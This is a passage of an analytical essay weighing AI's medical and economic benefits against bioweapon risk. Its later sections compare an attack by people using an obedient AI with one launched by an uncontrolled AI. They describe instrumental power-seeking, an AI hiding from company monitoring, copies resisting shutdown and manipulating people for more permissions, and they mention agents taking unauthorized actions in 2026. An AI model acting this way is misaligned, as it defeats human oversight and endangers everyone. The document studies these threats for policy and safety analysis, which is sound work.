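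These figures are about AI that kills everyone, but delay also has a downside in a superweapon scenario. About 62 million people die each year. If a new model could prevent one in 6,200 of those deaths, it would save 10,000 lives a year, as many as Righetti expects bioterrorism to take in his example. This is the best argument for accepting the risk, and people who count only the victims of an attack tend to miss it.

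As with Mythos 5, the prospect of longer lives is a better argument for giving the model to scientists than for selling it to everyone. Bostrom himself doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be an increase, and mentions bioweapons as one possible cause.

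In his model, this danger is a reason to launch superintelligence sooner, since superintelligence could help defend people. But it is also a reason to hold back the weaker systems that would spread the weapons.

### Future people

Bostrom leaves out future people. If they count as much as people alive today, extinction becomes much worse, because it also prevents their lives. In Jones's model, the extinction risk that is acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption then falls towards zero, if AI does not lengthen lives.

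If AI halves the death rate, the result reverses. With γ = 2 and much more weight on the future, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, so the world's population doubles. Somebody who cares only about the total amount of good life should then accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

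This is hard to believe, and it depends on AI being the only way people will ever live longer. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same thing in 200 years, society would be risking every later generation to get longer lives two centuries sooner. Bostrom showed in earlier work that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worth it to reduce the risk of extinction.

Most superweapons would leave survivors, so their effect on future people depends on whether civilization recovers. Anyone who doubts that unborn people should count can still support strong precautions. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They also think democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of the distant future, because this would demand extreme sacrifices from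 people alive now.

### Who gains and who is in danger

In Jones's model, everyone gets the same growth and faces the same danger, but rich and poor people would still disagree about whether to run the AI. With γ = 2 and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the average American should not want to run it at all, while someone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year, as most people in the world do, should want to run it for at least a short time. Bostrom argues similarly that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives the worst-off extra weight should move faster.

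That is a fair reply to comfortable people who want everyone to wait, but it assumes that the poor share in the benefits. A farmer gains nothing from AI if his income would grow by 2% a year with or without it and his local clinic never gets the new medicines. He would still face the danger of an engineered virus, so the highest risk he should accept is zero.

The people who decide may instead accept too much risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people should be willing to accept even more. An AI company's owners can also expect their share of the profits to be much larger than their share of the deaths. Jones says that developers impose huge costs on others, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

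### Risk without consent

People can't opt out of a world where strangers have AI-designed weapons, as a heart patient can refuse an operation. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58, complains that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Haggstrom lives to 65. He is worried about AI itself killing people, but he could make the same complaint about an engineered virus.

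Calculations based on averages can hide this problem. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk in his model can also mean the share of people expected to die. Read this way, even a plan that was certain to kill 96% of people would pass his simplest test, because the other 4% would live so long:

0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years on average, compared with 40 without the plan

Bostrom doesn't recommend this, and he stresses that his analysis supports no particular policy. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper still worried that people would quote it as a general argument for speed. Bostrom apparently replied that the interests of existing people are only one part of a sensible moral view, but worth studying separately.

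The example shows why it matters whether people know in advance who will die. Someone might reasonably accept a 10% chance of death in exchange for a much longer life. But a person who knows that their country won't get a vaccine in time has much less reason to agree, even if the average person gains.

Supporters of faster development can answer that nobody consented to delay either. A woman who dies of cancer a year before the cure arrives might complain that other people chose to wait. If every risk needed everyone's agreement, governments could neither permit a power station nor forbid a useful one.

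So it would be unreasonable to demand unanimous consent. But most people think it is worse to put a healthy person in danger than to be slow in rescuing a sick one. Doctors may not test a drug on unwilling patients, even if the tests would save more people than they killed. A government that exposes people to a new weapon should at least give them a say through their own governments and make sure they receive some of the benefits.

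### Keeping the benefits without the weapon

In Jones's first model, turning on the AI brings both growth and danger. He accepts that the model leaves out safety work, and that it may be best to wait until researchers have made the AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of pausing for safety work. After a 2025 update corrected an error in the code, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

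It is easier to separate the benefits from a superweapon than from an AI that might act against everyone. A company can block requests about viruses and still sell a model that writes software. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly chance of an attack that kills a tenth of humanity. On the scale where the world without AI scores 325, this scores:

7 / 0.022 − 1 / 0.122 ≈ 310

Society should refuse. Now suppose filters, customer checks and DNA screening prevent four out of five attacks but reduce growth to 9%:

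7 / 0.0204 − 1 / 0.1104 ≈ 334

AI is clearly worth having with the safeguards. A developer who compares a model without them only to having no AI overlooks the best option, which is a model with the safeguards.

Bostrom warns that slowing AI down can also backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and the controls needed to enforce a pause could become permanent. These are good arguments against a badly designed moratorium, but weaker ones against a filter on virus research or giving hospitals and software makers a few months' head start.

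### What must be true for the benefits to justify the risk

The medical benefits of AI can justify a small added risk of bioterrorism, even if AI improves medicine only modestly. But the benefits have to reach the people in danger, and they have to depend on accepting that risk. If a company could keep nearly all of the benefits while using a cheap filter, they don't justify selling the model without one.

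If a weapon could kill a large part of humanity, society also has to be able to recover from an attack and prevent the next one. That ability is much easier to assume in a model than to show in advance. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so anyone deciding whether to publish one should assume that the danger will continue after the first attack.

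## The same attack by a person and by an uncontrolled AI

How long the danger lasts after a first attack depends partly on who carried it out. Suppose an engineered virus kills 4 million people. In one version, five people planned the attack with help from an obedient AI system. In the other, an AI system that nobody can correct or switch off started it for its own ends. Doctors seeing the first patients couldn't tell which had happened. Someone might accept a small risk of the attack by people in return for AI's benefits, but refuse the same risk of the AI's attack. That is reasonable only if the attackers differ in what they can do before and after the release.

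Chin sketches a typical course of events for each danger, and a biological weapon appears in both. The two attackers differ at almost every other step:

| | Five people with an obedient AI | An AI that nobody can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Revenge, ideology or extortion, which very few people would take this far | Getting rid of people who might interfere with its goal |
| Resources | Some money, a laboratory and a rented AI system | Many copies of itself, perhaps stolen money, but no hands |
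| Detection | Members may talk, and suppliers or the AI company may notice | Copies may not inform on one another, but they run on somebody's computers |
| Adaptation | Difficult while hiding from the police | As fast as it can read the news |
| Repetition | Ends with the group's arrest, unless others copy the method | Continues until people shut down every copy |
| Institutions afterwards | Working, with other AI systems to help | Perhaps working, but unsure which AI systems to trust |

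### Before the release

An uncontrolled AI could have a reason to attack people without hating them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets out the usual argument, which philosophers call *instrumental convergence*. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system would have a reason to gather them whatever its final goal was, and people who might switch it off would be an obstacle.

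Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also discuss an objection by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that companies have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals. A system told to keep a business growing, for example, has more use for power than one told to book a flight. They regard the argument as credible but unproven, and think settling it would take extensive evidence from real systems.

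The objection is stronger for a pathogen than for other ways of taking power. Today people run the power stations and make the chips that AI needs, so an AI that killed too many people would soon stop working. That makes an early attack less likely, but it is less reassuring about an AI that could wait until robots were able to do those jobs.

The AI would have far more time to plan. Five people who each work 2,000 hours a year put in a total of 10,000 hours, and 10,000 copies of an AI system do the same in one hour. But all of that work is done at a computer, so to make a virus, the AI would have to hire or deceive people with a laboratory. The evidence from beginners suggests that practical work and materials are still serious obstacles. DNA suppliers could also refuse the AI's orders, just as they could refuse the group's.

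When a person attempts the attack, the AI company can help the defenders by reading suspicious requests, banning the account and calling the police. When an uncontrolled AI attempts it, the company may have lost control of the system without knowing it. Chin compares this to a conspiracy that shows almost no signs before it acts. The company still owns the computers and can record what each copy does, but it has to check those records with tools that the AI can't influence.

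### After the release

Police can arrest five people. Suppose that after each attack they have a 90% chance of stopping the group for good, while engineers have only a 10% chance of shutting down every copy of the AI. The expected number of attacks is one divided by that chance:

1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1 attacks by the group

1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 attacks by the AI

At 4 million deaths per attack, the group kills about 4.4 million people on average and the AI kills 40 million. These numbers are invented, and a 90% chance that police stop the group after each attack is optimistic, since police failed to stop Aum Shinrikyo after its first nerve gas attack.

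A group in hiding can do little about a vaccine programme. An uncontrolled AI could follow the programme's progress, try to disrupt it and plan its next attack accordingly. It might also be running in the hospitals and laboratories responding to the attack, or be closely related to the AI systems they use. Doctors would then have to choose between working without AI during an epidemic and relying on a system that might have the same fault.

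Chin uses the anthrax letters of 2001 as a precedent for biological misuse and the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent for a sudden loss of control. In Chile, the army overthrew an elected government six months after it had gained votes in congressional elections, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. The FBI was slow to solve the anthrax case but could keep working for as long as it needed, whereas the Chilean government that should have responded to the coup had lost power. The comparison makes an AI takeover look rather too easy, because the Chilean army had thousands of soldiers to carry out its orders.

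Investigators would first have to find out whether a person or an uncontrolled AI had carried out the attack. If they blamed the people whose laboratory the AI had used, they might arrest employees who knew nothing and leave the AI running. A terrorist group could exploit this uncertainty by claiming that an AI had acted by itself.

### Losing control for a week or for good

The comparison also depends on how much control people have lost. In a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort cases of lost control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A *deviation* does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

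Official definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether people can regain control. Stix and colleagues point out that the European Union's Code of Practice leaves this question open, while the *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases with no clear way to regain control.

If engineers shut the AI down a week after it released the virus, that would be bounded loss of control. The result would look much like the attack by the five people, with one epidemic and a society still there to deal with it. To compare the two kinds of attack fairly, we need to estimate how likely each is to stay limited. If we instead compare a terrorist attack that society survives with an AI takeover that it doesn't, our choice of examples decides the answer.

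### Why the human attack may be easier to accept

There is a good argument that the human attack is more likely to stay limited. The attackers are few and have little money, and almost everyone else opposes them. Obedient AI systems can help the police look for them and scientists design a vaccine. Afterwards the government can change the law to make the same attack harder for the next group. An uncontrolled AI might be more capable than anything the defenders have, and could keep attacking until no government was left to make such changes.

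A takeover that killed all 8 billion people would be 2,000 times as deadly as an attack that killed 4 million. If only expected deaths count, the risk of takeover that society accepts should be one two-thousandth of the risk it accepts of such an attack. Giving weight to later generations would lower the acceptable risk of takeover further.

The argument is weakest for a virus that can kill billions from a single release. Once such a virus is spreading, it no longer matters that the attackers were poor or that the police were about to find them. Survivors of the human attack would still have a better chance of avoiding extinction than survivors of the AI's attack, because no enemy would still be looking for them. But both attacks would pass Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and a society that would refuse the risk from the AI has little reason to accept the same risk from the five people.

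It also fails if attacks come faster than society can recover. Suppose each attack destroys 10 percentage points of a country's ability to respond, by killing nurses, closing laboratories and making people distrust the authorities, and the country rebuilds 2 points a year. If an attack comes every ten years, the country recovers long before the next. If one comes every two years, it loses 10 points and regains only 4 before the next, so after a decade it is 30 points down. Many unconnected groups with the same downloaded model could wear a country down as persistently as one uncontrolled AI, though they would be worse at coordinating. Martin's permanently vulnerable world is of this kind.

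Governments can also do lasting damage in response. If each attack has a 20% chance of producing emergency powers that never end, the chance that at least one of five attacks does so is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Constant surveillance has serious drawbacks even when it works. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also warn that a few people in command of an extremely capable AI could dominate everyone else. Such a tyranny might be as hard to reverse as an AI takeover, even though the AI obeyed its owners throughout.

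### How experts rate the two risks

The largest direct comparison is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates, read one another's anonymous reasons and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030, the highest of which was "catastrophic".

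| Average chance of catastrophic harm | If companies and governments carry on as they are | With practical, affordable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |

The 17% is the 9% plus the 8 points by which safeguards reduced the risk. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, weapons and dangerous capabilities both averaged 3.49. AI pursuing its own goals was not among the five most severe risks, so it can't have averaged more than 3.44.

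These experts therefore put misuse slightly ahead of loss of control for the next few years, but the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) includes the 17% for AI with its own goals. The two estimates also come from different groups, since 84 experts claimed knowledge of the first risk and 125 of the second.

The categories also don't match the two attacks well. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, from AI with the wrong goals and from accidents, so both versions of the virus attack could belong there. One expert, asked about AI pursuing its own goals, imagined a system that has access to a laboratory and creates a deadly virus while trying to solve a problem for people. People would have lost control of that system even though it had no plan to take over.

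"Catastrophic" is also much broader than it sounds. It includes more than a million deaths, the worldwide loss of privacy, and financial losses above $100 billion. One expert wrote that cyberattacks already cost more than that each year. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens by mentioning only harm "that could kill millions" and gives the full definition further down.

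The biosecurity specialists' higher estimate, 1.5% a year for an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, comes to about 7% over five years. That is a third of the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, even though the epidemic estimate's death threshold is only a tenth as high. Either much of the 21% comes from cyberattacks, financial damage and other weapons, or the Delphi panel was considerably more worried than the biosecurity specialists. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than people with good forecasting records.

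The top level has no upper limit, so it covers both a million deaths and human extinction. If misuse mostly threatens the lower end of that range and loss of control mostly threatens the upper end, the two could have similar percentages but enormously different expected deaths. The study also stops in 2030, so it leaves out any takeover that would need more capable AI than people will have built by then.

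### An older survey and two personal estimates

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance specifically about existential catastrophes, and 75 replied. Martin's study uses this survey and dates it to 2019, but Clarke and his colleagues say they ran it in August 2020. Respondents divided probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Three scenarios involved AI systems that shape the future in ways people didn't intend, either suddenly or gradually. The remaining two were war and deliberate misuse.

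Martin reports that war, misuse and "other" together had about 40% of the probability, going by the medians. "Other" alone had 20%, which leaves about 20% for war and misuse combined. These are shares of the danger, since the survey asked what would have gone wrong if something did. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe would get a 2% chance from war and misuse:

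0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The survey is six years old, and the researchers had little confidence in their answers. Most of them also worked at organisations dedicated to studying AI risk. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns that people who find the whole subject silly may not have answered earlier surveys. That probably affects estimates of the overall probability of disaster more than how researchers divide it among scenarios, though people who chose their careers because they feared uncontrolled AI may also give that scenario a larger share.

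A few people have published separate estimates for AI takeover and other catastrophes. In a 2023 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 percentage points from AI takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He put the total chance of a takeover higher, at 22%, because he thought many takeovers would leave most people alive. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from AI with the wrong goals and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, whether or not AI helps cause them.

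Both men presented their numbers as rough personal judgements. Together with the surveys, their estimates are good evidence that people who take uncontrolled AI very seriously don't regard misuse as minor by comparison. The estimates and surveys cover different periods and different disasters, so we can't tell from them which danger is larger. Even if we could, the smaller risk might still be unacceptable. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, and the estimated risks from weapons and cyberattacks stayed above that level even with safeguards.

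### How each danger affects the other

A weapon that people can build is also available to an uncontrolled AI. If a DNA supplier will ship a dangerous sequence to anyone who pays, it will ship one to an AI with a stolen credit card. DNA screening, masks and early detection protect against both attackers, so governments undervalue these defences if they count only the terrorist attacks prevented. Chin expects most protection against a sudden loss of control to come early, from halting the development of AI that is becoming too dangerous. But in his example the AI still has to make a biological weapon, so later defences could at least slow it down. They would do less against an AI that could find a route other than biological weapons.

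Making AI more obedient can make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many methods for getting AI to follow its designers' intentions work just as well for designers with bad intentions. One common method, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make it refuse dangerous requests, but anybody with enough access can use the same method to make it comply. Without some training of this kind, the model would be less useful to an attacker.

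A partly obedient AI could combine the risks of human misuse and of an uncontrolled AI. Suppose it carries out each step of a plan as instructed 90% of the time, and any disobedience ruins the plan. A five-step attack would succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵), while a hundred-step scheme to rule a country would almost always fail. Partial control might therefore prevent a lasting dictatorship but not a single release of a virus. In the other 10% of steps, the AI would also be doing something its users had not asked for.

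Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it is possible in principle to reduce one danger without increasing the other. Their suggestions include AI with goals limited in time and scope, and AI that gives weight to everybody's interests, so that no small group can turn it against the rest. But if the second kind of AI is to refuse even its makers' order for a weapon, it must also stop them from retraining it to obey. Its makers would then no longer control it, and they could not fix it if its idea of everybody's interests was slightly wrong.

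Keeping powerful AI in a few hands gives terrorists fewer places to get help, but it could leave nobody able to respond if those few systems fail. Suppose each developer has a 1% yearly chance of losing control of its AI. With ten independent developers, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If the other nine can contain the problem 95% of the time, the chance of an uncontained failure is:

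0.096 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5% a year

Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of losing control of its AI. A single developer would have nobody to help contain it, so the risk of an uncontained AI would be 1%. With ten developers, that risk rises to 1.9% if the other nine succeed in containing the AI only 80% of the time. The case for spreading AI more widely therefore depends on whether AI systems can contain one another, which nobody has tested against a highly capable system that was trying to escape. Developers who copy one another's methods may also have the same fault at the same time.

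Defence against misuse may require AI that people don't fully trust. After an outbreak, a government would want a vaccine in weeks, and the quickest way might be to let the most capable AI available direct laboratories and factories. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for a task, and warn that future systems might manipulate people into granting more. In an epidemic, though, every extra human check could delay the vaccine and lead to more deaths, so officials would be under great pressure to remove those checks. If people then found that they couldn't correct the system, officials would already have given it access to laboratories it previously lacked.

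AI agents took unauthorized actions on real systems in 2026, so a government that accepts the superweapon risk because its other AI risks are under control has to demonstrate that control. Stix and colleagues suggest testing a system before each new use, monitoring it closely and preparing emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They expect such precautions to remain necessary even if researchers learn to give AI the right goals, because the system could still malfunction. A government could settle parts of an emergency plan before an epidemic begins, including which laboratories may never take orders from an AI system and who has the authority to switch it off.
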